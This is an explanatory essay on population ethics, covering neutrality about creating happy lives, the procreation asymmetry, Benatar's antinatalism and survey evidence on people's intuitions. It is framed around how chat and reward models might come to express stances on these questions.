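# Which population ethics language models express when asked about creating lives

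## The question of creating lives, and what it means for a model to take a stance

Population ethics is the study of how to judge outcomes that differ in how many people exist or in who they are. Much of ethics can ignore such differences because most choices seem not to affect who exists, but many choices do. In *Population axiology*, a 2017 survey of the field, Greaves gives the examples of having another child, dividing medical resources between the young (who may go on to have children) and the old, and paying for condoms in the developing world.

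A user might type the simplest question in population ethics to a chatbot: "My partner and I could have another child. The child would have a happy life, and nobody else would end up better or worse off. Would it be good if this child were born?"

Parfit (1984) put nearly the same question in *Reasons and Persons*. In a case he calls the Happy Child, a couple know that if they had a child, they would love it, its life would be well worth living, and other people would not on balance suffer from its existence. They are undecided because they have reasons of their own both for and against, such as the effect on their careers. The case isolates the question of whether the child's own good life counts in favour of having the child. Some people think it does and that it might settle the couple's decision, while others think it gives them no moral reason to have the child.

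If the chatbot answers yes, its answer implies that an extra happy life makes an outcome better for the child's sake, regardless of how it affects the grandparents. Parfit points out that someone who holds this view will naturally come to think that enough extra lives could make up for everyone living somewhat less well, and must then say how many would be enough.

"No" is harder to read, because it can mean that the birth would not make things better or that it would make things worse. Anyone who means "worse" owes an explanation of why a life that the child would be glad to have counts against the world. (Some views supply one. If what matters is average welfare, a happy child who is less happy than the average drags it down.)

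A model that replies "It makes no difference" is taking a stance with large practical consequences, even if the reply sounds safe. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, gives the example of safer roads. The people saved may have children, who have children in turn, and the welfare of all these descendants will generally far exceed that of the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety leave the descendants out, and most of us would too. Broome argues that only the thought that creating lives is ethically neutral could justify this. If that thought is wrong, a great many public decisions, including those about global warming, leave out welfare that should count.

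### Welfare levels and the zero point

All three answers depend on the phrase "happy life", which philosophers have tried to make more exact. They assign each person in each outcome a welfare level, a number for how good that person's life is for them. The scale must make it meaningful to call one improvement twice as large as another, but it doesn't determine what makes a life good. Parfit sorts the candidates into happiness, the fulfilment of desires, and lists of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. He also thought that lives can be compared only roughly, so the precise numbers are a convenience.

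Zero on this scale marks a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who has it. A life above zero is worth living. The position of zero matters little when the populations being compared are the same size, but it can decide the result when their sizes differ. Ten people at level 5 have a total welfare of 50, while twenty people at level 2 have a total of 40, so anyone who ranks populations by total welfare prefers the ten. If the scale is relabelled so that every level is 5 points higher, the totals become 100 and 140, and the same ranking favours the twenty, although nobody's life has changed. Ranking by average welfare would favour the ten on either scale.

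Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, makes the comparison with temperature and asks what could non-arbitrarily fix the zero point between good and bad lives. Parfit had said that a good life is better than nothing and a bad one worse than nothing, but it is unclear what "nothing" means here. If the ketchup has run out, vinegar on your chips may be better than nothing, where "nothing" means plain chips. A dying person who wonders whether to linger on can make the same sort of comparison, using the life already lived as the baseline, but a whole life has no earlier part to compare with.

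One solution is to define a good or bad life by comparing it with never existing. Brown doubts that this comparison is meaningful, since a person who never exists has no life to compare with the actual one. Annabelle, for example, has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her. It seems coherent to agree that her life is bad but deny that coming into existence harmed her, yet under this definition they are the same claim.

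Subtracting the bad in a life from the good works as a test of whether the life is good if pleasure and pain trade one for one. But some philosophers hold that pain counts for more, say double. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worse than a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain, even though the first would be called "good" for having more pleasure than pain and the second "bad" for having less. Setting zero at an empty life, such as that of someone permanently in a coma, avoids this problem, but it won't satisfy people who think an empty life is itself bad. Brown also examines definitions based on how a life's value rises and falls over time, and concludes that they work only if one rules out certain theories of welfare.

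So the zero point is usable but imprecise, which matters when writing questions about it. The phrase "a life barely worth living" leaves readers to imagine the life. A common illustration is a life whose only goods are muzak and potatoes. The textbook chapter *Population ethics* mentions an argument that such a life is not worth living at all. A person or model that agrees will object to a world full of such lives for a reason unrelated to their number.

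### Better outcomes, duties, and whether to have the child

People asked whether the outcome with the happy child is better often reply that nobody has to have children, or that the planet is crowded. Both replies may be true, but neither is relevant to the question.

Parfit uses "better" to compare outcomes, not to judge the morality of people or acts. For example, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had never occurred, though no one did wrong by letting it happen. A ranking of outcomes in this sense is called an axiology. Greaves argues that every plausible moral theory needs one, because even theories with strict rules about what one may do leave some room for caring how things turn out.

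A moral theory can rank one outcome above another without making it a duty to bring about the better one. It may forbid certain ways of producing good results, or leave people free to put their own projects first. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, warn that someone can judge one state of the world better than another and still think it permissible, or even required, not to bring it about. Their example is the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push one person into its path.

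It is easy to infer that a life has no value from the fact that nobody has a duty to create it, and good philosophers have done so. In an article for *Oxford Economic Papers*, Broome considers a couple who choose to have no child, although the child would almost certainly have a good life and harm nobody. Intuitively, they do nothing wrong. The argument then assumes that it is wrong to make the world less good than it could have been, other things being equal, and concludes that the child's life would have had no value in itself. That assumption is weak. Most people think the world would be better if more of us gave a kidney to a stranger, but they don't think everyone with two kidneys is doing wrong. Greaves makes a similar point about procreation, that the couple might have some moral reason to create a happy life, but other reasons, moral or not, might easily override it. By 2005 Broome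 had separated the two questions. He defined "neutral" as neither good nor bad, and set aside as contentious how goodness connects with what anyone ought to do.

The crowded planet is relevant to a further question, whether this couple should have this child given the effects on everybody else. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) separated the direct effects of a birth, meaning the new person's happiness, from its indirect effects on parents, neighbours and the public. He thought people have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable or who would substantially reduce the happiness of others. He could think of only one case in which there might be a duty to have children, when a population will suffer unless it grows, and he thought this was exceedingly rare.

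The indirect effect of new people on scarce resources can't explain why we feel no pull toward creating happy lives but want to preserve lives already under way. Broome points out that existing people also use up resources every year they stay alive. Yet nobody concludes that we should be glad to be rid of them, and we pay for hospitals to keep them alive.

Ordinary advice reveals almost nothing about a model's stance on population ethics. If a real couple asks whether to have another child, a chatbot will probably bring up money, sleep, work and the older sibling, and say that the decision is theirs. This may be excellent advice, but it doesn't answer whether the world is better with a happy child in it.

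### How the field took shape

In 1967, Narveson defended utilitarianism, the theory that the rightness of acts depends on their effects on happiness. Critics had said that it obliges people to have as many children as possible, so long as those children would be more happy than miserable. Narveson replied with a fable in which the king of Fervia announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise sharply, because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the realm. The average does rise, but only because the king has changed who counts as a Fervian, and no one who heard the speech is any happier. According to Narveson, a couple who claim to increase the general happiness by having a happy child make the same mistake, because the child didn't exist before and so hasn't become happier.

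Narveson (1973) wrote the best-known sentence in the field in *Moral problems of population*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He later gave up utilitarianism but kept this conviction. He argues in *Population and Having Children Now* that nobody has a general obligation to promote happiness, and that people who want children, can afford them and injure no one else should go ahead.

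Parfit drew these scattered arguments together in *Reasons and Persons*, which Caviola and colleagues credit with establishing the framework that population ethics still uses. One of the book's central cases is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now. She will give the child a bad start, though its life will still be worth living. If she had waited some years, she would have had a different child with a better start. Most people think it would have been better to wait, but the actual child has no complaint, because it would never have existed if she had. Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem. It also arises for a policy of using up natural resources. The policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after three centuries everyone alive owes their existence to it, even if it has left them badly off.

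Parfit could explain such cases when both outcomes contain the same number of people, using the principle that it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He wanted a principle that also covered outcomes with different numbers of people, and gave it the placeholder name Theory X, but did not find it. Greaves reports that much of the later literature consists of attempts to find it, and every candidate so far faces some serious objection.

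### Chat models, reward models and stances

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A developer first trains it on an enormous amount of writing, which probably includes philosophers on every side of the debate about creating lives, as well as sermons, advice columns and parents' forums. At that stage the model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. A chat model is a language model that the developer has trained further to converse with users.

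Much of this further training depends on judgements about which answers are good. Often, people pick the better of two answers to the same question, though sometimes another model picks. The developer can't collect a human verdict on every answer used in training, so it trains a separate model, called the reward model, which users never see, to predict the verdicts. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers the judges would probably have preferred. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use other methods, so the reward model is one of several influences on the chat model.

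Suppose a reward model scores "yes, a happy life is a wonderful thing" slightly above "morally, it makes no difference", perhaps only because the judges liked the warmer tone. Over many rounds of training, that small gap could push a chat model toward answering yes, even if nobody at the company held a view on the matter.

A model's stance is the view that best fits the pattern of its answers or, for a reward model, its scores. One answer is not enough to identify it. If a model says that creating a happy child is good, its answer fits the view that more total welfare is better. It also fits the view that higher average welfare is better, provided the child would be happier than average, and the view that an added life is good only if its welfare is above some positive threshold, provided this child's would be. Distinguishing these views requires further questions in which the child is less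 happy or the population is larger.

A stance in this sense is like a legislator's voting record. One can call the record protectionist and use it to predict the next vote without knowing whether the legislator believes in tariffs or is keeping a donor happy. The gap between answers and beliefs may well be wider for a chat model, because the same model can write a persuasive essay for either side on request, and its usual answer may reflect caution it learned in training for other reasons. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such systems have beliefs at all, but we can record a model's answers without settling that dispute.

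Research on people calls for similar care. Caviola and colleagues compare ordinary people's judgements with utilitarian theories, but say that this doesn't make those people utilitarians. They still treat participants' answers as reports of what they believe, and it is unclear whether a model's answers can be treated that way.

Some models may have no stance on creating lives. If a chat model answers every question on the subject with a fair summary of philosophers' views, its answers are consistent, but no view in population ethics fits them better than any other.

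## Is it good to add a happy life?

Many people say that a happy child's birth would make the world neither better nor worse. Broome calls this view the intuition of neutrality. It concerns only the child's own good, so someone who accepts it can still count the birth's effects on other people.

In *The Value of a Person*, Broome tries to make the intuition precise with what he calls the constituency principle. It applies to two states of affairs that contain the same people, except that one has an extra person with a good life. The principle ranks them only by how things go for the people who exist in both. For example, Ann might be born in a village that consists of Bob and Carol. If her birth leaves Bob and Carol no better or worse off, the village is exactly as good with her as without her, however good her life is. If Bob enjoys her company a little, the village is better with her, but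 only because Bob is better off.

*The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* describes a neutral range of welfare levels within which adding a person makes no moral difference. Almost nobody thinks this range includes every possible life. It has a lower limit, since most people see strong reasons against creating a child whose life would be dreadful. It may also have an upper limit, in which case adding an extraordinarily joyful life would improve the world, even though adding an ordinarily happy one would not.

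The procreation asymmetry combines neutrality about creating happy lives with opposition to creating miserable ones. Jeff McMahan named it "the Asymmetry" in 1981, in an article that rejected it. His version concerns reasons for action, not the value of outcomes. If a child's life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to create the child. If the life would be worth living, that is no reason to create the child, "or only a relatively weak" one. Many later philosophers drop this qualification, as *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* does, and hold that there is no reason at all. Someone who gives happiness half the weight of misery could accept McMahan's wording but not the stricter one.

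Neutrality and the asymmetry are verdicts about cases, and a person-affecting view is a theory that might explain them. Its core claim is that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Caviola and colleagues show that neutrality follows if we also assume that one outcome can be better for Ann than another only if she exists in both. Ann exists in just one of the two villages, so her birth isn't better for her, and if it makes no difference to Bob and Carol, it isn't better for anyone.

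The same reasoning implies that the birth of a child who would live in agony would not be worse for anyone either. To reach the asymmetry, a person-affecting theorist has to hold that existing can be worse for someone than never existing but can never be better. This looks lopsided, though Jacob Nebel argued in 2019 that it is easier to defend than it looks. A theorist who thinks existing can be better for Ann will give up neutrality and count her happy life as an improvement. So a model's "neutral" answer to the question about the happy child may or may not fit a person-affecting view.

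### Broome's argument against neutrality

Broome thinks that neutrality is attractive but cannot be right. Three outcomes illustrate why. Everyone except Ann has the same life in all three. Ann never exists in the first, lives at welfare level 50 in the second, and lives at level 60 in the third. Both levels are comfortably good.

1. By neutrality, the outcome with Ann at 50 is exactly as good as the outcome without her.
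2. By neutrality again, the outcome with Ann at 60 is exactly as good as the outcome without her.
3. Two outcomes that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other. Ann at 50 is therefore exactly as good as Ann at 60.
4. An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better. Ann at 60 is therefore better than Ann at 50.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the principles behind them must be wrong. It is hard to give up the principle that favours Ann at 60, because Ann exists in both of those outcomes and is happier in one. Even Narveson, in his slogan, favours making people happy. It is possible to give up the principle about equal goodness, and the philosopher Larry Temkin, for one, has been prepared to abandon that sort of consistency in rankings, but most people would do so only as a last resort.

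That leaves neutrality. The argument would work just as well with levels 50 and 50.1 as with a gap of ten points, so at most one level of welfare can be neutral in the sense of "exactly as good". If only level 50 were neutral, adding Ann at 51 would improve the world and adding her at 49, with a life well worth living, would make it worse, which is hardly what people meant when they said that her birth makes no difference.

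Most defenders of neutrality reinterpret it to mean that the world with Ann is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without her. The two worlds are incomparable, or "incommensurate" in much of the literature. Similarly, someone choosing between nursing in Leeds and translating in Lisbon may find neither job better, yet a slightly higher salary for the nursing job would not decide the choice, as it would if the jobs had been exactly equal. In the same way, Ann at level 50 and Ann at level 60 can both be incomparable with no Ann, while Ann at level 60 is still better than Ann at level 50. This removes the contradiction and allows a range of levels to be neutral.

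Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is greedy, meaning that it cancels out goods and harms that ought to count. Suppose that Bob lives at 70 if Ann never exists, and at 60 if she exists and lives at 50. Bob's loss is bad and Ann's existence is neutral, so we would expect the outcome with Ann to be worse. Now consider a third outcome, in which Bob stays at 70 and Ann lives at 35. If 35 is in the neutral range, this is not worse than the outcome without Ann. But Bob at 60 and Ann at 50 is better than Bob at 70 and Ann at 35, since the same two people have more welfare in total and share it more equally. Bob at 60 and Ann at 50 therefore can't be worse than the outcome without Ann, even though Bob has lost ten points. Climate change may well both harm people who will exist anyway and change how many people there are, so it could raise the same problem.

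In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), Rabinowicz replies that we can accept greediness. On his account, two outcomes are incommensurate if one person may reasonably prefer the first and another the second. It then seems less strange that Bob's loss doesn't settle which world is better, since a reasonable person might mind the loss and still prefer the world with Ann in it. Broome also suspects that apparent incommensurateness is only vagueness about where the neutral level lies, but Rabinowicz thinks there can be both.

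A strict believer in the asymmetry seems committed to welcoming human extinction, because any large future population will include some miserable people and the happiness of everyone else counts for nothing. Greediness avoids this conclusion. If happy additions are greedy, they can also cancel out a small amount of misery, so the populated future is not worse than the empty one.

Asking about Ann can reveal which kind of neutrality a person or a chat model expresses. It is contradictory to call both births "exactly as good" as no birth and then prefer Ann at 60 to Ann at 50, but it is consistent to hold that preference while saying that neither birth can be ranked against no birth.

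### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Johann Frick bases his defence of the asymmetry on reasons instead of the value of outcomes. He developed it in a dissertation, *'Making people happy, not making happy people'* (2014), and an article, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He argues that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on those people existing. He thinks other philosophers are wrong to treat welfare as something to promote as much as possible.

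Promises work this way. Someone who has promised to be at the station at noon has a reason to be there, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. The only failure is making a promise and breaking it. The same reasoning applies to having children if the standard is "if a child exists, its life goes well". A couple meet this standard if they have no child or a happy one, and violate it if they knowingly have a miserable one. The standard therefore gives a reason against creating the miserable child but no reason to create the happy one, which is the asymmetry.

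Frick also aims to explain why the 14-year-old girl in Parfit's Non-Identity Problem should wait to have a child, even though she would then have a different child. One drawback of his approach is that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which other options are available.

Frick's critics have concentrated on the analogies. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider the account more plausible than earlier ones but find fault with how it explains the asymmetry. Aaron (2022) examines the supposed parallels one after another and concludes that they fail. It is easy to see why promising is a doubtful parallel. A promise made and kept may leave the world no richer than if nobody had promised anything, whereas a happy life contains friendships, jokes and good meals that would otherwise not have happened. (Aaron has not given up on the asymmetry,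 and a year later offered a new explanation of it under the modest title *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*.)

*Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about valuable states with reasons that concern the person who has the welfare. The choice between these reasons may be a false one, because a couple can want a child to exist for the child's own sake without regarding it as a container for welfare.

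The strict asymmetry also seems to imply that nobody should ever have children, because every real life contains some suffering, which counts against creating it, while the happiness in it counts for nothing. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, avoids this by separating reasons that require from reasons that permit. The danger to yourself permits you to stay out of a burning building, but it doesn't require you to. On Pummer's view, Ann's future suffering is a requiring reason against creating her, and her future happiness is a permitting reason in favour. Her happiness can therefore justify having her, but a couple who don't want a child need no justification for not having one.

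### Benatar's argument that existence is always a harm

The South African philosopher David Benatar embraces the conclusion that Pummer wants to avoid. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people whose lives go very well. The argument rests on four claims:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
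4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

Benatar then compares a life with never existing. Never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain, because pain is bad and its absence is good. Benatar holds that the pleasure in a life gives existing no corresponding advantage, because pleasure is good but its absence is not bad for someone who never exists. By this argument, never existing is better than any life that contains pain, even a blissful one with a single pinprick.

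Few people dispute the first two claims. Benatar supports the other two by appealing to common reactions. We feel sorry for people who suffer in distant countries, but we don't mourn happy Martians who never existed. Parents can regret having a miserable child for that child's sake, but it would be odd for them to regret not having a happy child for that child's sake.

The main objection to the claim about absent pain is that it is unclear for whom the absence is good. Benatar answers that we can judge the absence by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure, so by the same standard the absence of pleasure would be bad.

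Critics of the claim about absent pleasure point out that something can be worse without being bad. An empty plate isn't bad when nobody is hungry, but a good dinner may still be better. If a life contains 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and absent pleasure counts as zero, existing is 90 units better on pleasure, and the pain need not outweigh that. Benatar denies that absent pleasure should be scored this way and offers the case of two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy can't recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. The analogy is weak because quick recovery is worth having only as a remedy for illness, and pleasure isn't a remedy for anything.

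The reactions that Benatar cites also have other explanations. People may fail to mourn the Martians because they have never thought about them, or because nobody had a duty to create them. Neither explanation would show that the Martians' happiness would have no value. The argument would look stronger if most people, when asked directly, said that adding a happy person does not make the world better.

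### How ordinary people answer

McMahan wrote in 1981 that the asymmetry agrees with common sense, and Frick wrote that it strikes many people as highly plausible. For decades nobody checked these claims about what people think. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, checked them with Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay.

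Respondents read about a happy couple with two children who are deciding whether to conceive another. They then said whether each of seven facts was an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. Two of the facts mattered for the study, that the child would have an especially good and happy life and that it would have an especially bad one, not worth living. The others included that the couple would soon inherit a fortune and that the child would be especially good at sports. Spears discarded the tenth of respondents who gave perverse answers, such as that a good life counted against having the child.

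Of the remaining 232 people, 74.1% thought that both the happiness and the misery were relevant. The strict asymmetric answer, that only the misery was relevant, came from 12.5%. Another 8.6% thought that neither was relevant, and 4.7% that only the happiness was. Spears then asked 186 other people to rate just these two facts on a nine-point scale and got nearly the same result, with 74.7% treating both as relevant and 15.1% giving the asymmetric answer. A chat model that consistently gave the strict asymmetric answer would agree with many philosophers and about one in seven of these respondents.

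In the first survey, people who considered the happy life before the miserable one were about 12 percentage points less likely to count both. In both surveys, this order effect appeared mainly among people who did badly on three trick arithmetic questions, which psychologists use to measure whether someone stops to reflect. Spears takes this as a sign that the asymmetry is a quick reaction that some people overcome when they think. That may be right, but people who have just said that misery counts against a birth may also want to look consistent when asked about the happy child.

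In another experiment, Spears showed each of 426 people a single number for the child's quality of life, from 0 for the worst possible life to 10 for the best. Each extra step raised the share who counted it in favour of having the child by about 5 percentage points. This is difficult to square with strict neutrality, since more people counted a life at 9 in favour than a life at 7. But a straight line through the answers puts the share at only about 53% for the best possible life, compared with about 75% who counted the worst possible life against having the child. Without a miserable life for comparison, nearly half did not see a perfect life as a reason to have the child, so the finding that three quarters of people count both happiness and misery seems to depend partly on asking about both.

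Caviola and colleagues criticize Spears's question as indirect because it is about what should influence a couple, not how good the birth would be. They asked about outcomes instead. Participants first saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (a neutral state) to +100 (the greatest bliss). In Study 2a, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people at level 0. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). In Study 2b, 369 other Americans imagined either an empty world or one with ten billion neutral people. Each rated the addition of either a happy or an unhappy person, and then of a neutral one. The mean ratings were as follows.

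| World before the newcomer | Happy newcomer (+100) | Unhappy newcomer (−100) | Neutral newcomer (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people (Study 2a) | 5.06 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Nobody (Study 2b) | 5.64 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| Ten billion neutral people (Study 2b) | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.04 |

Ratings for the happy newcomer were above 4, the neutral midpoint, in every world, so participants were not neutral about happy lives. They judged that the unhappy newcomer made things worse by about as much as the happy one made them better. In the empty world, for instance, the happy newcomer scored 1.64 above the midpoint and the unhappy one 1.62 below it. This symmetry surprised the researchers, who had expected misery to count for more, as it did in their experiments on mixed populations.

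This symmetry is less certain than the rejection of neutrality. Study 2b had 85 to 99 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. The researchers also did not preregister the two studies or use a precise calculation to choose the sample sizes. The results are evidence against a strict asymmetry, but a mild one is still possible.

World size mattered a good deal. Participants thought adding a happy person was better, and adding an unhappy person worse, in an empty world than in a full one. Someone who cares only about total welfare would see no difference, since the happy newcomer adds 100 units in either case. Someone who cares only about average welfare would see a huge difference, because the newcomer sets the average of an empty world at 100 but raises the average of ten billion neutral people by only a hundred-millionth of a point. The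 participants' answers fall between the two. We can't learn much more from them, because adding a blissful person to a world of neutral people is an improvement by almost any standard except the view that adding happy people is neutral.

### Whether the surveys measure the right thing

Participants may have been thinking about the newcomer's effect on other people. There is some sign of this in Study 2a, where they rated even a neutral newcomer as a slight improvement, although nothing in that person's own life could make it one. But in the world of ten billion, the preference for neutral newcomers almost vanished, while the happy newcomer still scored well above the midpoint. The empty world is better evidence against this explanation, because the happy newcomer received its highest ratings there even though there was no one else to benefit.

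Spears tested the same worry directly with 264 people. Half of them read that the parents, their other children and everyone else would be just as well off whether or not the couple had the baby. Reading this made no detectable difference to how much the child's quality of life counted. With only twelve people for each combination of wording and quality of life, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though probably not one large enough to explain the whole result.

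A more serious problem is that an average can hide distinct groups. The mean of 4.74 in the full world could arise if everybody mildly favoured the happy newcomer, or if a neutral majority of 60% chose "equally good" and the other 40% gave ratings averaging 5.85. Bruers, Treich and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report two expert reviews of these experiments for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. An anonymous reviewer made this complaint about averages, and Reinstein asks for medians and full distributions, which should be easy to produce because the data are public. Spears's surveys are more useful on this point because they show how many respondents were neutral. About 21% in the first and 22% in the second considered the child's happiness irrelevant, so neutrality about happy lives is a minority view there, but not a rare one.

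The anonymous reviewer also suspects that the studies force people into a utilitarian way of thinking that they may not share. In Study 2b, Caviola and colleagues let participants say that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know the answer. Fewer than 2% did so, which suggests that people find the question intelligible. But neither of those responses fits someone who agrees with Rabinowicz that the worlds with and without the newcomer are incommensurate. That person understands the question and has an answer, but the closest option is "equally good", the form of neutrality that Broome's argument refutes. The surveys have therefore not measured how many people hold the version of neutrality that philosophers find easiest to defend.

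All the participants in both sets of studies were Americans who take surveys online. Even within that population, about 17% of women gave the strict asymmetric answer in Spears's first survey, compared with about 7% of men. The anonymous reviewer wants researchers to repeat Study 2a around the world and check whether people in countries where life is harder are less favorable to adding a neutral person. The other reviewer, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, and expects the answers to change with the options offered. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

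## How much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering

Most real populations contain both happy and miserable people, so judging them requires deciding how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering. Caviola and colleagues open by asking whether a world has improved if it goes from 1 billion happy and 1.5 billion unhappy people to 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy people forty years later. These figures roughly match the numbers of people outside and inside extreme poverty in 1950 and 1990, though many poor people are happy and many richer people are not.

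Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight and say that it has. Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, and there is now more of it, so they say that the world has become worse. Both views, and many between them, fit on one scale if we write the value of a population as

value = total happiness − *w* × total suffering

where *w* is the weight on suffering. Classical utilitarianism sets *w* at 1. Weighted views, which philosophers often call weak negative utilitarianism, set it higher. As *w* grows without limit, happiness matters less and less by comparison, and strict negative utilitarianism lies at the far end, where happiness drops out altogether.

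Suppose every happy life in the example counts as 1 and every unhappy life as −1. The world has gained 2 billion happy people and half a billion unhappy ones, so it has improved if *w* is below 4 and worsened if *w* is above 4. If *w* is 2, the later world is better than the earlier one, but its total is still negative, so it would be better if neither world existed.

That last verdict raises a mild form of a well-known objection to strict negative utilitarianism, which *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) examines. If only suffering counts, someone who could end all life ought to do it, and most people are sure that this would be wrong. Giving suffering a finite weight reduces the problem but does not remove it, because any weight above 1 implies that some populations with more happiness than suffering would be better off not existing.

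Some views don't fit on the scale because they hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Negative utilitarianism* describes a threshold version, in which enough happiness can outweigh suffering only up to a certain point. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a conclusion of this kind from two main premises and some structural assumptions. One premise is that no number of slightly bad lives is as bad as a group of truly terrible ones. The other is that adding happy people makes an outcome worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, however many happy people there are.

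Roughly, the argument starts with any number of happy people and adds slightly bad lives until the two groups together make the world worse. Replacing the slightly bad lives with terrible ones makes it worse still, so no number of happy people can make up for the terrible lives. A classical utilitarian will reject the first premise, since enough slightly bad lives add up to any total. Mogensen leaves open whether to accept the conclusion.

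### Intensity and weight

Someone can believe that suffering is usually more intense than happiness and still set *w* at 1. If they rate an hour of torture at −300 and an hour of being newly in love at +100, it takes three hours of love to make up for one of torture. Another person may rate both hours at 100 but set *w* at 3, and will reach the same answer. The two disagree only about cases in which the happiness and the suffering are equally strong. If a dull headache is as intense as the pleasure of a good sandwich, the first person thinks one sandwich makes up for the headache, while the second thinks it takes three.

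Caviola and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason why the factual claim about intensity might be true. An animal that fails to avoid a danger may die, while one that misses an opportunity usually gets another. Facts about animals could not establish the claim about weight, because it is a moral claim.

The distinction assumes that happiness and suffering share a scale. Knutsson points out in another essay that this assumption is highly controversial, and that without such a scale it is unclear what giving suffering "more weight" means. One way to create a common unit is to ask people what they would trade. If someone judges an hour of a pleasure followed by an hour of a pain to be neutral overall, we can call the two equally intense for that person.

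### Three experiments on mixed populations

In Study 1a, Caviola and colleagues split 474 Americans into two groups and asked the first to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt extremely happy, as if they were falling in love, and the others always felt extremely unhappy, as if someone were torturing them. Participants gave the percentage of happy people that would make the world "overall positive rather than negative", meaning it would be better for the world to exist than not. The mean answer was 75.6%.

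An answer of 75% means a ratio of three happy people to each unhappy one. A strict negative utilitarian would have to answer 100%, and a classical utilitarian who thought love and torture equally intense would answer just over 50%.

The second group imagined that everyone had the same mixture of happiness and suffering, and said how much of the time people would have to be happy. The mean was 75.0%, almost the same as in the first group. Across both groups, women required more happiness than men (78.4% against 72.4%), or about 3.6 times as much happiness as suffering, compared with 2.6 times for men. Participants who were less willing to relive their worst day to relive their best one also required more happiness, though the correlation was weak.

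Ratios calculated from averages can mislead. If one person answers 50% and another answers 99%, the mean is 74.5%, or about three to one, but their individual ratios are one to one and ninety-nine to one.

Study 1a leaves open whether participants weighted suffering more heavily than happiness or reasonably thought that torture is more intense than love. In Study 1b, 356 people saw the −100 to +100 scale used in Studies 2a and 2b, on which −1 and +1 are very mild states. The researchers varied whether the happy people were mildly or extremely happy and whether the unhappy people were mildly or extremely unhappy.

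The last column below shows the weight that would explain each average if participants took the scale literally, with mild states at level 1 and extreme states at level 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Implied weight on suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
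| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 1.6 | about 160 |

No single weight even roughly fits all four rows. A classical utilitarian would want about 99% of people to be happy when mild happiness has to make up for extreme suffering, and would accept about 1% when extreme happiness has to make up for mild suffering. The average participant's answer moved only from 82% to 62%. People seem to have started from a comfortable majority of 72% and shifted it ten points either way for intensity. David Althaus, one of the researchers, makes fun of this result in a comment on Magnus Vinding's essay *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, saying that participants accepted a world in which 82% of people enjoy bland potatoes and barely audible muzak while the other 18% endure torture.

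The researchers had also predicted that people would demand a larger majority when both states were extreme than when both were mild. The averages differed in the predicted direction, at 72.0% for extreme states and 64.6% for mild ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

Study 1c is the best evidence that people give suffering extra weight. The researchers told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equal in intensity. They explained, using the trade described above, that people in this world would consider an hour of each to be neutral overall, and slightly more happiness than suffering to be positive. The researchers excluded four other people who refused to accept this.

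The mean answer was still 61.8% for the share of happy people and 60.4% for the share of happy time in each life, or about 1.5 parts happiness to 1 part suffering. Afterwards, 83% of participants said they had assumed happiness and suffering were equally intense, and the results for them alone were the same. So differences in intensity can't fully explain why participants required more happiness than suffering, at least if they understood their own assumptions.

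The most common answer was 51%, the first whole number at which happiness outweighs suffering if the two count equally. In total, 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, compared with about 20% when both states were mild in Study 1b. A sizeable group therefore seems to weigh happiness and suffering equally, while others require much more happiness, which raises the mean. People may weigh suffering one and a half times as much as happiness on average, even if most individuals do not.

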